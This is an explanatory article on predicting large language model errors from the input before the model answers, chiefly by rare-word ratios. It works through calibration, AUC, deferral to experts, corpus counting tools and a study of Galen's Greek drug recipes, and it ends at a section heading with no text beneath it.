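# Predicting where large language models fail from the input, and using the prediction to guide trust

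## What it means to predict a model's failure before it answers

A large language model generates text using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. People use these models to translate, summarise, write code and answer questions, and some of the output is wrong. Failure prediction means estimating how likely the output is to be wrong for a particular input. Most methods examine the output, but an input-side predictor computes a risk score from the input alone, before the model answers. It can use, for example, the share of rare words in a text. People can then use the score to decide which answers to accept and which to have an expert check.

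Predicting failure matters most to a reader who cannot check the answer. The Greek physician Galen (about 129 to 216 CE) left a book of drug recipes, mostly for plasters to heal wounds, that runs to some 102,000 words. According to *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, 2026), nobody has translated it into English. A historian of medicine who knows no Greek can paste a page into a chatbot and get clear English in about a minute. If the translation names the wrong copper compound, the sentence will read just as smoothly, and the historian will have no way to notice the error.

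### Fluency and accuracy

Translation researchers distinguish fluency, which is how natural and grammatical a translation is in its own language, from adequacy, which is how well it preserves the meaning of the source. A reader can largely judge fluency from the translation alone. But adequacy is a relation between two texts, as Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) argue in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, so judging it requires both. A model's fluent English comes from the enormous amount of English in its training text, whatever the source language, so a fluent translation from Greek is poor evidence of how well the model knows Greek.

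An experiment in a language museum in Washington, D.C., shows how poorly readers detect translation errors when they don't know the source language. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 452 visitors four short Spanish messages with English translations, two of them faulty, and asked them to rate each translation and pick the picture that matched the message. One Spanish sentence about stepping on letters and signs in many languages was mistranslated as an instruction to write them, which matched the wrong picture. Visitors with good Spanish noticed errors of every type, but the 63 visitors with no Spanish noticed none, not even clumsy English that other English speakers had spotted in a pilot test.

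### What an average leaves out

The historian might look up the model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test items whose results are usually averaged. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) shows the limits of an average with six imaginary self-driving systems that each succeed on 62.5 percent of journeys. One fails on winding roads and another in fog, while two fail in ways that no simple rule captures, if there is a pattern at all. A passenger setting out on a foggy morning learns almost nothing from the 62.5 percent about whether that journey will succeed. A passenger who knows that their car fails in fog can check the weather before leaving.

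Averages from real tests can also hide failures. In Zainaldin and colleagues' study, translations from the drug book averaged 79.9 out of 100, but most passages were good and two were very poor. A useful predictor needs a feature that distinguishes passages like those two before the model translates them.

### Common words, rare words and specialist writing

Word rarity is a candidate predictor of failure because a model sees less evidence about rare words during training. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the piece that actually came next more probable. Repeated over a vast amount of writing, this gives the model detailed statistics about which words go together and a good deal of knowledge about what they refer to. But the model can learn about a term only from passages that contain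 it or something related to it, so a word that occurs in three sentences gives it much less to learn from than one that occurs in a million.

Word frequencies are extremely uneven in every language. They usually follow Zipf's law, named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, under which a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one divided by its rank. The hundredth most common word therefore appears about a hundredth as often as the most common one. In English, about a hundred words make up about half of all running text. About half of the distinct words in a large collection appear only once. Collecting more text does not eliminate such words, because new text brings new rare words.

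Specialist writing uses many rare words. The names of minerals, plants and diseases may be familiar to a pharmacist but hardly occur in general prose. Zainaldin and colleagues suggest that the digitised Greek in the models' training data is mostly literary, which would leave the vocabulary of ancient pharmacy thinly covered. Outsiders can seldom inspect training data, so researchers count words in a reference corpus, a body of text that stands in for it. A low count is a reason to expect errors, but that prediction still needs testing.

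### How to judge a risk score

Testing a predictor means comparing its scores with the model's actual errors. In a hypothetical example, a predictor sorts 100 passages into three groups before a model translates them. Experts then check every translation and find a serious error in 16.

| Group | Passages | Predicted risk | Failures found | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 15% | 12 | 60% |
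| Middle | 30 | 5% | 3 | 10% |
| Low | 50 | 1% | 1 | 2% |
| All | 100 | 5% on average | 16 | 16% |

AUC, which many papers write as AUROC, measures how well the score ranks failures above successes. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table has 16 failures and 84 successes, which make 1,344 pairs. The failure has the higher score in 1,059 of them and ties in 226, so the AUC is 0.87.

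If the experts had only had time to check 20 passages, a review budget of 20 percent, they would have started with the high group and found 12 of the 16 failures. Recall, the share of all failures that are flagged, would have been 75 percent. Precision, the share of flagged passages that are failures, would have been 60 percent. Checking 20 passages at random would have found about three failures. A budget of 50 percent covers the middle group too and raises recall to 94 percent, but precision drops to 30 percent, and the experts spend most of their time on sound translations.

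The score ranks passages well, but its probabilities are badly wrong. A probability is calibrated if it matches the observed rate, so that items with a predicted risk of 10 percent fail 10 percent of the time. Passages in the high group had a predicted risk of 15 percent but failed 60 percent of the time. The predicted risks add up to 5 failures, but there were 16. No passage had a predicted risk above 25 percent, so a project that used that threshold to choose passages for expert review would not have sent any.

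Replacing the three predicted risks with 60, 10 and 2 percent corrects the calibration but leaves the AUC at 0.87, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Similarly, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model that inflates its confidence in every answer by the same amount keeps its AUC. Conversely, a predictor that gave all 100 passages a risk of 16 percent would match the overall rate exactly but be useless for choosing which to check. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) describe a similar case in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, in which a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60 percent of the time.

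Two common summary measures treat that constant score very differently:

- Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual rates, weighted by group size. It is 0.11 for the table as it stands, and zero both for the corrected score and for the constant one.
- The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0. Lower is better. The corrected score gets 0.085, the original 0.126 and the constant 0.134.

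Detectors that rank outputs better are not always better calibrated. *HalluScan* (2026) compared methods for detecting false statements in model output. The method with the second-best AUC, a modest 0.64, gave most outputs scores between 0.05 and 0.20, but the actual rate of false output in that range was between 39 and 69 percent. Another method was well calibrated but ranked outputs barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.53.

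Even with a fairly high AUC, using the predictions to reduce errors can mean withholding many correct answers. Yona and colleagues put typical published AUCs at 0.70 to 0.85 for factual questions when the prediction uses the model's own confidence signals. They simulated a model that is wrong 25 percent of the time and withholds its least confident answers until the error rate among the rest is 5 percent. With an AUC of 0.71 it must withhold 52 percent of its correct answers, and with 0.85 about 28 percent. The loss becomes negligible only at an AUC of about 0.95 or higher. Buyers of models rarely get the data they would need for such a calculation. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public documentation of nine recent models and found no calibration figures.

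### Before, during and after

A risk score can come from the input, from the model's internal state once it has processed the input, or from the finished output. The earlier the score is computed, the less information it can use. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes P(correct | input), the chance before the model answers that it will get this input right, from P(correct | input, reasoning, answer), the chance that the answer it gave is right.

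An input-side predictor needs no access to the model. A library could score every page of an untranslated book before using a commercial translation system whose workings are secret, then decide which pages to translate by machine. Some input-side predictors are simple counts. Others are assessors, separate models trained on past results to predict whether another model will succeed on a given input. But because these predictors use only the input, they give a page the same score whether its translation turns out good or bad.

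The internal state is the long lists of numbers that the model computes while processing the prompt. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights fitted to earlier successes and failures. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used one small model's state at the last piece of the prompt to predict whether its code would pass the tests. On 444 programming tasks, these predictions had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.66 for predictions from prompt length alone. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, found that probes fitted to trivia questions also worked on other sets of factual questions.

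Probes may predict failure less well as models think for longer. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) raised one model's reasoning effort on mathematics problems. Its success rate rose from 86.6 to 92.0 percent, but their probe's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe still reached 0.76, so much of the signal was there but harder to extract. Probes also require access to a model's internals, which customers of commercial services seldom have.

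Output-side checks need the answer. A second model may rate it, or the first model may answer several times so that a program can measure how much the answers disagree. Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, point out that the second approach takes more computation with every extra answer. Waiting for even one answer adds time. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), a confidence estimate took 25 to 44 milliseconds before the answer and tens to hundreds of seconds after it. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the confidence that models expressed before and after answering, and found that the later figures were better calibrated and more predictive, though generally by modest margins, with the largest gains in mathematics.

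### Calibrated trust and deferral

A good score is useful only if it changes how people rely on the model. The terms for describing this come from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that dealt with autopilots and factory controls. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what a system can do, and it leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until they ran aground. Distrust is trust that falls short of what the system can do, and it leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers.

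Lee and See call the match between trust and capability calibration. They separate it from resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. They add specificity, the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function of the system or follows its changes from moment to moment. Calibrated trust in the full sense is reliance that rises and falls with the system's actual reliability on the case at hand, so matching trust to the overall record is not enough. For the 100 passages, a reader who knows that 84 percent of the translations are sound, and trusts each of them to that degree, is right on average but trusts the high-risk group far too much, since only 40 percent of it is sound, and the low-risk group too little, since 98 percent of it is.

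People who distrust a model's answer also need an alternative to it. Xiao and colleagues found that visitors who didn't speak Spanish often relied on doubtful translations because they couldn't judge them and had no alternative, not because they believed them. Deferral provides an alternative by passing a case to a human expert instead of accepting the model's answer. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) evaluates such a scheme partly by the share of would-be errors that reach review and the share of wrong decisions that escape it. If the historian defers the 20 high-risk passages, 12 errors reach an expert and 4 escape among the 80 translations accepted unread. If the historian defers 50, only one error escapes, but the expert has to read 35 sound translations. Which is better depends on how the harm from an error compares with the value of the expert's time, and a decision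 rule can make that comparison exact.

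## How the rarity of an input is measured

The basic rarity score is the rare-term ratio, the share of a passage's words that appear fewer than a set number of times in the reference corpus. This ratio depends on several choices the researcher makes.

### From a passage to a number

The calculation that Zainaldin and colleagues used for Galen's Greek has five steps:

1. A program splits the passage into words.
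2. It reduces each word to its dictionary form, or lemma, so that "sores" counts as "sore". The Galen team used a free program called Stanza.
3. It looks up how often each lemma occurs in the reference corpus. Theirs was the Diorisis corpus, which Vatri and McGillivray (2018), in *The Diorisis Ancient Greek Corpus*, compiled from 820 literary texts. These run from Homer to the fifth century CE and contain 10.2 million words.
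4. It marks a lemma as rare if the count is below 50 or if the corpus lacks it altogether.
5. It divides the number of rare lemmas by the number of lemmas in the passage.

Greek needs the second step because its words change their endings so much. Crowell's *Progress in machine parsing of ancient Greek* reports eleven forms of the noun for "spear" in one set of annotated texts. Without lemmas, the count for that noun would be split among the eleven forms, and some of them would look rare.

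Zainaldin and colleagues also computed two related measures. The not-found ratio includes only lemmas that are missing from the corpus. Mean Zipf frequency has no threshold and averages how common the words are on a logarithmic scale. For a passage of n words, where c is a word's count and N is the number of words in the corpus:

- rare-term ratio = (number of words with c below 50) ÷ n
- not-found ratio = (number of words with c = 0) ÷ n
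- Zipf value of a word = log10(1,000,000,000 × c ÷ N), and mean Zipf frequency is the average of these values over the passage

A word's Zipf value is the base-10 logarithm of its occurrences per billion words, so each whole step up the scale means a word is ten times as common. *SUBTLEX-UK* (van Heuven, Mandera and colleagues, 2014) introduced the scale for research on reading. In its corpus of British television subtitles, "dumpling" has a value of about 3, "muffin" about 4 and "bedroom" about 5. The paper places the border between low-frequency and high-frequency words somewhere between 3 and 4. The Galen threshold of 50 occurrences in 10 million words falls in that range, since it equals 5,000 per billion and log10(5,000) is about 3.7.

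A count of zero has no logarithm, so van Heuven and colleagues add 1 to every count and add the number of distinct words to the size of the corpus. An unseen word then gets a score of 0.70 in their full corpus of 201 million words, but 2.23 in the 5.8 million words from a channel for preschool children. The score is higher in the smaller corpus, where a word's absence is only weak evidence that it is rare.

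Suppose a recipe reads "Boil litharge in vinegar, then spread the plaster on sores" (litharge is a lead oxide). The counts below are invented for a corpus of 10 million words with 50,000 distinct lemmas. The Zipf values include the correction for zero counts.

| Lemma | Count | Zipf value | Below 50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 500,000 | 7.70 | no |
| in | 200,000 | 7.30 | no |
| on | 60,000 | 6.78 | no |
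| then | 20,000 | 6.30 | no |
| spread | 900 | 4.95 | no |
| boil | 300 | 4.48 | no |
| sore | 120 | 4.08 | no |
| vinegar | 49 | 3.70 | yes |
| plaster | 19 | 3.30 | yes |
| litharge | 0 | 2.00 | yes |

Three of the ten words are rare, so the rare-term ratio is 0.30. One is missing, so the not-found ratio is 0.10. The mean Zipf frequency is 5.06.

Small differences in method can change these numbers a lot. If the program ignores "the", "in", "on" and "then", as some studies do with common function words, the ratio rises to 0.50 and the mean Zipf frequency drops to 3.75. One more occurrence of "vinegar" in the corpus would lower the original ratio to 0.20 but hardly affect the mean. The ratio is especially unstable for short passages, since each word here can change it by ten percentage points, compared with half a point in a passage of 200 words.

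### The source novelty index

A passage can also be unusual in its phrasing, or in having no close parallel elsewhere. Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, combined several such properties in a score for passages in Pali, the language of the Theravada Buddhist canon. Much of the canon repeats fixed formulas, while other passages are terse or technical. The score, called the source novelty index, is:

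source novelty index = [z(rare words) + z(rare character sequences) − z(repeated formulas) − z(similarity to nearest passages)] ÷ 4

The z puts the four parts on a common scale. It is the passage's value minus the average for all passages, divided by the standard deviation, so 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The parts are:

- Rare words: the share of content words that occur in no more than 10 documents of the Pali corpus. Metzger leaves out words shorter than four characters and a few common particles.
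- Rare character sequences: the share of five-character runs that occur in no more than 3 documents. "Litharge" contains four such runs: litha, ithar, tharg and harge. This count needs no dictionary forms, and a new compound made of familiar parts will look less rare than a wholly unfamiliar word.
- Repeated formulas: how many of a selected set of recurring phrases, five to ten words long, the passage contains.
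- Similarity to nearest passages: the average similarity between the passage and the five others most like it. The program compares their runs of three to five characters and gives more weight to runs that few passages share. Two passages with nothing in common score 0, and two with the same mix of runs score 1.

The index subtracts the z-scores for formulas and similarity because formulas and close parallels make a passage more familiar. If a passage has z-scores of 1.2 for rare words, 0.8 for rare character sequences, −0.5 for formulas and −1.1 for similarity, its index is (1.2 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 1.1) ÷ 4, or 0.9.

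Metzger gives the parts equal weight, so a low score on one can offset a high score on another. A passage that names several obscure plants inside a common formula may get an average score, even though the formula doesn't help a model with the plants. The index also measures rarity only relative to the Pali canon. A value of 0.9 means that a passage is unusual for the canon, which is a good guide to a model's exposure only if the model learned its Pali mainly from there.

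### Counting entities

Counting words can be a badly misleading way to measure the rarity of a question about a person, place or organisation. Writers may call the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, "Buffalo", "the Bills" or "the team", and "Buffalo" can also mean a city or an animal. Entity frequency is the number of times a text mentions a particular person, place or organisation, under any name.

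Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, counted entities in this way throughout English Wikipedia. They combined human editors' links with the output of an entity linker, which matches a name to the entity that best fits the context, and a coreference program, which works out what phrases such as "the team" refer to. This produced 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities.

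The team compared this index with plain text search on 1,000 entities, using an AI model to judge whether each passage found was about the entity. The index found more correct passages than text search for 66 to 80 percent of the entities, depending on the type of search. As the number of results grew, the index's precision stayed above 97 percent, while the precision of text search fell to 84 percent for a search on the standard name and to 27 percent for one that ignored capitalization and included every known alias. Adding aliases to a text search therefore seems to be a poor substitute for identifying which entity each name refers to.

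Co-occurrence counts how many stretches of text mention two entities together:

co-occurrence of A and B = number of text windows that contain both A and B

Gottesman and colleagues trained small models on the annotated Wikipedia text and asked them factual questions. How often a question's subject and answer appeared together tracked accuracy better than the count for either one alone or Wikipedia page views, a common measure of popularity. Larger models did better on pairs that appeared together in at least 100 passages, but size made little difference for rarer pairs. Co-occurrence was still only loosely related to accuracy. Between one test and the next, a model learned some facts from ten or fewer passages and forgot others mentioned in more than a thousand.

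Co-occurrence can predict failure from the input only if the input names both entities, as in a sentence for translation or a yes-or-no question. Otherwise, the calculation needs the answer. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts occurrences of single entities before the model answers and checks pairs as the model writes.

### Searching trillions of words

Reading through a whole training corpus for every query would be far too slow. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, made such searches fast with a suffix array, which lists every position in a text in the alphabetical order of the words that follow. For "to be or not to be", with the words numbered 1 to 6, the order is:

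| Position | Text from that position to the end |
|---|---|
| 6 | be |
| 2 | be or not to be |
| 4 | not to be |
| 3 | or not to be |
| 5 | to be |
| 1 | to be or not to be |

The program stores the original text and the list of positions: 6, 2, 4, 3, 5, 1. All occurrences of a phrase are in one unbroken block of the list, so the program can count them by finding where the block starts and ends. "To be" fills the last two entries, so it occurs twice. To find each boundary, the program checks the middle of the list, rules out half, and repeats with the half that remains. This takes about 40 steps for a list of a trillion positions.

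Infini-gram counts how often a phrase of any length appears in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in less than 20 milliseconds on average. Its index takes 7 bytes per token and stays on disk, so counting requires no specialised AI chips. A precomputed table of every five-token sequence in that corpus would take 28 terabytes, nearly three times as much as the index, and couldn't be used to count longer phrases.

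*INFINI-GRAM MINI* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) searches 46 terabytes of text, mostly from the web, using a compressed index 44 percent of the size of the text. Searches are slower, taking up to 0.4 seconds for a phrase of ten characters or fewer and up to 25 seconds for one of a thousand. The tool searches raw characters, so a count for "tin" will include "tincture" unless the query has a space on each side. Both tools find only exact matches, so to count a Greek noun in all its forms, a researcher has to search for each form and add up the results.

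Such counts are most informative when they come from the corpus the model was trained on. The Allen Institute for AI published the training data for its OLMo 2 models, so researchers can count how often a term appears in it and then test whether a model can answer questions about that term. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a main corpus of about 3.9 trillion tokens. More than 95 percent comes from the web, and the rest includes code, academic papers and mathematics.

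A term's count in the corpus may differ from the number of times it appeared during training. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) went through the corpus once, the 13-billion model about 1.2 times and the 32-billion model about 1.5 times. A term that occurs 100 times in the corpus therefore appeared roughly 100, 120 and 150 times during this training. All three models were later trained on other data as well. For the next generation of models, *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a mix of 6 trillion tokens from a pool of 9 trillion, and notes that the released mixes are reconstructions of what the training runs sampled.

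### The same fact under different names

A model may answer a question about a person correctly under one name but incorrectly under a less familiar one. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens. They built RedirectQA, a dataset of 15,888 pairs of questions that differ only in the name. The pairs came from 14,672 facts and Wikipedia's redirects, which send readers from an alternative name to the main article. For example, Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. In a reverse case, it answered that José García Castro played baseball, but correctly answered that Pepillo II, the same man, played soccer.

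In a pilot study with Pythia-12B and 14,489 pairs from an older set of questions, replacing the main name with an alternative changed whether the answer was correct in 23.7 percent of pairs. The published counts imply that 2,821 answers went from right to wrong and 608 from wrong to right. So about 40 percent of the answers that were correct under the main name were wrong under the alternative.

The main experiment covered 13 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and none was fully consistent. Larger models were often more consistent. Differences in spelling, accents or punctuation reduced consistency the least, while aliases and abbreviations reduced it the most. Initials such as "NYT" for *The New York Times* were particularly hard.

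Nishida and colleagues then asked whether accuracy depends on how often the training text mentions the entity or on how often it uses the particular name. They could do this only for the ten models with public training data. For Pythia-12B, accuracy had a correlation of 0.22 with entity frequency and 0.18 with the frequency of the name, using logarithms of both counts. Since common entities tend to have common names, the team also computed partial correlations, which measure what each count adds once the other is known:

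| Questions (Pythia-12B) | Added by entity frequency | Added by frequency of the name |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Main name | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| Alternative name | 0.15 | 0.06 |

The count for the name used in a question improves prediction beyond entity frequency if the name is an alternative one, but adds essentially nothing if it is the main one. This suggests that models carry over some, but not all, of what they learn under one name to others. How much each count contributes varies between models. For the largest OLMo 2 model, the name count contributed slightly more overall than entity frequency did (0.08 against 0.06). A risk score for factual questions should probably include both counts.

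All these correlations are weak. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in accuracy between questions. The analysis left out every name that the entity linker never found in the training text, which reduced the 30,560 versions of the questions to 4,284 for the Pythia models. A rarity score would flag those names first, but the study can't show how well a count of zero predicts failure.

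### Where the counts mislead

The Galen study tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whose training data is secret. Its counts therefore come from a substitute corpus, Diorisis, and their accuracy depends on how closely Diorisis resembles that data. Zainaldin and colleagues argue that Diorisis is suitable because the models' Greek probably came largely from similar open collections, such as the Perseus Digital Library, which Diorisis also draws on. This is plausible but hard to check. The training data may also include Greek drug names from dictionaries or English scholarship, which Diorisis does not cover.

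The reference corpus should resemble the model's training data rather than the text being translated. A corpus of ancient medical writing would probably make a worse predictor for Galen, because many of his ingredients would pass the threshold of 50 and lose their warning, even though they would be no more common in the training data. Psychologists similarly need a corpus that reflects what people read and hear. Van Heuven and colleagues found that word counts from television subtitles predicted British readers' word recognition speed better than counts from the British National Corpus, a broad collection of mostly written English.

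Errors in finding dictionary forms can make ordinary words look rare. Crowell tested Stanza on words outside the 3,000 most common in Greek. It failed to return a real dictionary entry for 18 percent of them in a work by Xenophon and 27 percent in a modern poem in Homeric style, though the second figure overstates the problem because the poet coined some of the words. The test accepted any real entry, even the wrong one, so the true error rate may be higher. Such programs sometimes invent a dictionary form, which will then have a count of zero. Diorisis also contains errors, because it was annotated by a program, with 91 percent accuracy according to *The GLAUx corpus*. Two correct programs can also disagree. Greek has two variants of a verb meaning "scatter", *diarripto* and *diarripteo*, and if Stanza returns one while the corpus uses the other, the count will be too low.

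Rarity scores also miss common words with specialised meanings. In Galen, *energeia* can mean "activity" in general or the "function" of an organ, and *pepsis* can be "concoction" or "digestion". Pali terms such as *dukkha* and *dhamma* appear throughout the Buddhist canon, and the English chosen for them affects how readers understand the doctrine. A passage full of such words could have a low rare-term ratio and still be very hard to translate. Counting each sense separately would help, but a program would first have to identify the sense of each occurrence, and that is much of the difficulty in translating these words.

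Misspellings cause the opposite error, because a typing error will usually look like a very rare term even if the model handles it correctly. When van Heuven and colleagues removed words that appeared in only one broadcast, mostly typing errors and noises such as "aaaarrrrgh", they lost more than half of the distinct words in their corpus but only 0.2 percent of the running text. In RedirectQA, models generally handled misspelled and mistaken names better than aliases. In an old text, though, a word with no match may indicate a real problem. The 1827 edition of Galen's drug book contains errors, and Zainaldin and colleagues warn that models may confidently translate a corrupt passage into nonsense.

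The threshold is also arbitrary, and it does not carry over from one corpus to another. Fifty occurrences in Diorisis is 5 per million words. At that rate, a word would occur about 17 million times in the 3.3 trillion words of web pages that make up most of OLMo 2's corpus, giving a model ample evidence about it. Min and colleagues set their threshold for that corpus at 1,000 occurrences, a rate about 20,000 times lower than the Diorisis threshold. Comparing the ratio with measures that use a different threshold or none can show whether the choice matters. For the ten passages from Galen's drug book, the rare-term ratio, the not-found ratio and mean Zipf frequency predicted translation quality about equally well, so the choice of 50 probably made little difference there.

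## The Galen study: rare terms and failed translations

Galen wrote both continuous argument and dense technical lists, so the difficulty of his Greek varies widely. Zainaldin and colleagues chose one work of each kind. *On Mixtures*, an expository book of about 28,000 words on the balance of qualities in the body, has two recent English translations. The technical work, *On the Composition of Drugs according to Kinds*, has no English translation. The team wanted to learn how well models translate Greek when there is no English version to imitate, and what makes them fail.

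### Sixty translations

The team divided each work into ten roughly equal parts and took the opening passage of each, about 220 words of Greek. They had three commercial models from 2025 translate each of the 20 passages once: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 (which the study calls ChatGPT) and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They prompted each model to work as a classical philologist, preserve technical terminology and return only the translation, without explanations, so the models could not add notes about uncertain words.

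Specialists checked all 60 translations against the Greek without knowing which model had produced them. At least two people marked the errors in each translation, and the team then discussed every error until they agreed on its type and severity. This is careful work, but agreement reached through discussion doesn't show how often two experts working alone would agree. The specialists could also still tell which passages were hard, even though they didn't know which model had translated them.

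The scoring adapts Multidimensional Quality Metrics, a standard system for marking translation errors. The team counted wrong or inconsistent terms as terminology errors, and mistranslations, omissions, additions and renderings that were too strong or too weak as accuracy errors. A minor error costs 1 point, a major error 5 and a critical error 25. A fourth grade, neutral, costs nothing. The score adjusts for length:

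quality score = 100 − 100 × (minor errors + 5 × major errors + 25 × critical errors) ÷ word count

Gemini's translation of passage 8 from the drug book, for example, had 5 minor errors, 2 major and 4 critical, for a penalty of 5 + 10 + 100 = 115 points. Its score of 65.8 implies a word count of about 336, which is apparently the length of the English, since the Greek has only 222 words. ChatGPT's translation of the same passage had 15 minor errors, 2 major and 13 critical, for a penalty of 350 points. At a similar length, the formula would give slightly less than zero, but the recorded score is 0.0, so scores probably can't go below zero.

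Critical errors affect the score most, but one lowers the score of a translation of this length by only about 7 points. The team counted 95 or more as a high pass, 87 to 95 as a low pass and anything below 87 as a fail. A translation with one critical error and little else wrong could therefore still pass. For readers who can't check the Greek, the team added a stricter rule under which a single critical error fails the translation.

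### Two passages that failed

*On Mixtures* averaged 95.2. Of its 30 translations, 29 passed on score alone and 26 passed the strict rule. The drug book averaged 79.9, with 19 passes on score and 13 under the strict rule. Its ten passages, in order of their rare-term ratio, scored as follows:

| Drug-book passage | Rare-term ratio | Claude | Gemini | ChatGPT | Critical errors, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
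| 1 | 0.149 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.170 | 97.9 | 95.8 | 95.7 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.171 | 89.8 | 95.2 | 97.1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.193 | 89.7 | 90.5 | 88.4 | 3 |
| 7 | 0.193 | 94.2 | 93.9 | 97.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.200 | 83.0 | 88.3 | 65.9 | 6 |
| 9 | 0.205 | 92.8 | 94.9 | 82.8 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.233 | 88.8 | 85.4 | 86.0 | 3 |
| 8 | 0.407 | 21.8 | 65.8 | 0.0 | 26 |
| 10 | 0.434 | 54.2 | 25.2 | 36.0 | 17 |

(The study's supplement counts 92 rare lemmas out of 232 in passage 8, which is 0.397. The difference affects nothing below.)

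All three models failed on passages 8 and 10, which averaged 33.8. No other passage from either work had a ratio above 0.24. The other eight drug-book passages averaged 91.4, within four points of *On Mixtures*. No model was reliably best on the hard passages, since Gemini did best on passage 8 and worst on passage 10. Each model made only one attempt, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

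The average of 91.4 makes the other eight passages look safer than they are. Of their 24 translations, 11 contained at least one critical error.

Most of the critical errors were about substances. Of the 57 in the drug book, 20 concerned mineral compounds, 15 plant names and 7 the properties of drugs. Terminology accounted for three quarters of all errors in the drug book, compared with 44 percent in *On Mixtures*. The models had no such trouble with common technical terms like *dynamis* ("capacity") and *krasis* ("mixture"), so technical vocabulary was a problem mainly when it was also obscure.

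### Testing the correlation

The main result is a correlation of −0.97 between the rare-term ratio and the average quality score across the ten drug-book passages. A correlation of −1 would mean that the passages, when plotted, lie exactly on a downward-sloping straight line. Squaring −0.97 gives 0.94, so the ratio accounts for 94 percent of the variation in quality among the passages.

The correlation is based on only ten passages, and two of them strongly affect it. Cook's distance measures how much a fitted line moves when one point is left out. Passages 8 and 10 had values of 1.50 and 2.03, well above the team's warning level of 0.40. Without them, the correlation weakens to −0.71 and the explained variation falls to 50 percent. The p-value is then .051, so if rarity and quality were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about one time in twenty. With eight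 points, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.94 to roughly zero.

A rank correlation uses only the order of the passages, which limits the influence of extreme values. It is −0.88 for all ten passages of the drug book and, calculated from the published scores, about −0.8 without passages 8 and 10. This suggests some relationship among the other eight passages. *On Mixtures* shows almost no sign of one, with a correlation of about −0.1. However, its ratios range only from 0.094 to 0.188 and nearly all its scores are high, so there is little variation for any predictor to explain.

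The team also chose rarity as the predictor after noticing that the mistranslated terms were obscure, and computed the ratio to back up that impression. The −0.97 therefore describes how well rarity fits the errors in these passages. Testing whether rarity predicts errors would require new passages, with ratios computed before anyone marks the translations.

For a reader who needs to know which translations to trust, it is more useful to ask how often each range of ratios produced a critical error. The study's tables give these figures for both works together:

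| Rare-term ratio | Passages | Translations | With at least one critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.20 | 15 | 45 | 8 (18%) |
| 0.20 to 0.24 | 3 | 9 | 7 (78%) |
| 0.40 and above | 2 | 6 | 6 (100%) |

If a critical error counts as a failure, the ratio has an AUC of 0.87, both for all 60 translations and for the drug book alone. That is good for such a simple count, though it comes from only 20 passages. A warning on only passages 8 and 10 would catch 6 of the 21 translations with critical errors. Lowering the cut-off to 0.20 would catch 13, with two false alarms. The other eight are in passages below that cut-off.

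The data don't show at what ratio translations become unreliable, because no passage has a ratio between 0.24 and 0.40. Quality might fall steadily across that range or collapse at any point in it. Zainaldin and colleagues warn about ratios above 0.30, but 0.25 or 0.39 would fit their results just as well. They also suggest that quality is consistently high below about 0.20, and report that only one drug-book translation in that range failed the strict rule. Their error table lists four such failures, three of them in passage 5 (ratio 0.193), where all three models made a critical error.

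More passages could fill the gap with fairly little effort. The drug book has enough text for about 460 passages of this length, and a program could compute the ratio for each before any model translates them. Researchers could then pick passages with ratios between 0.24 and 0.40 for experts to mark.

The cut-offs would probably change with different software or a different corpus. Even in *On Mixtures*, 14 percent of the lemmas count as rare, and four fifths of those are missing from Diorisis. That is a lot for expository prose, and incorrect dictionary forms probably account for part of it.

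### Other explanations for the failures

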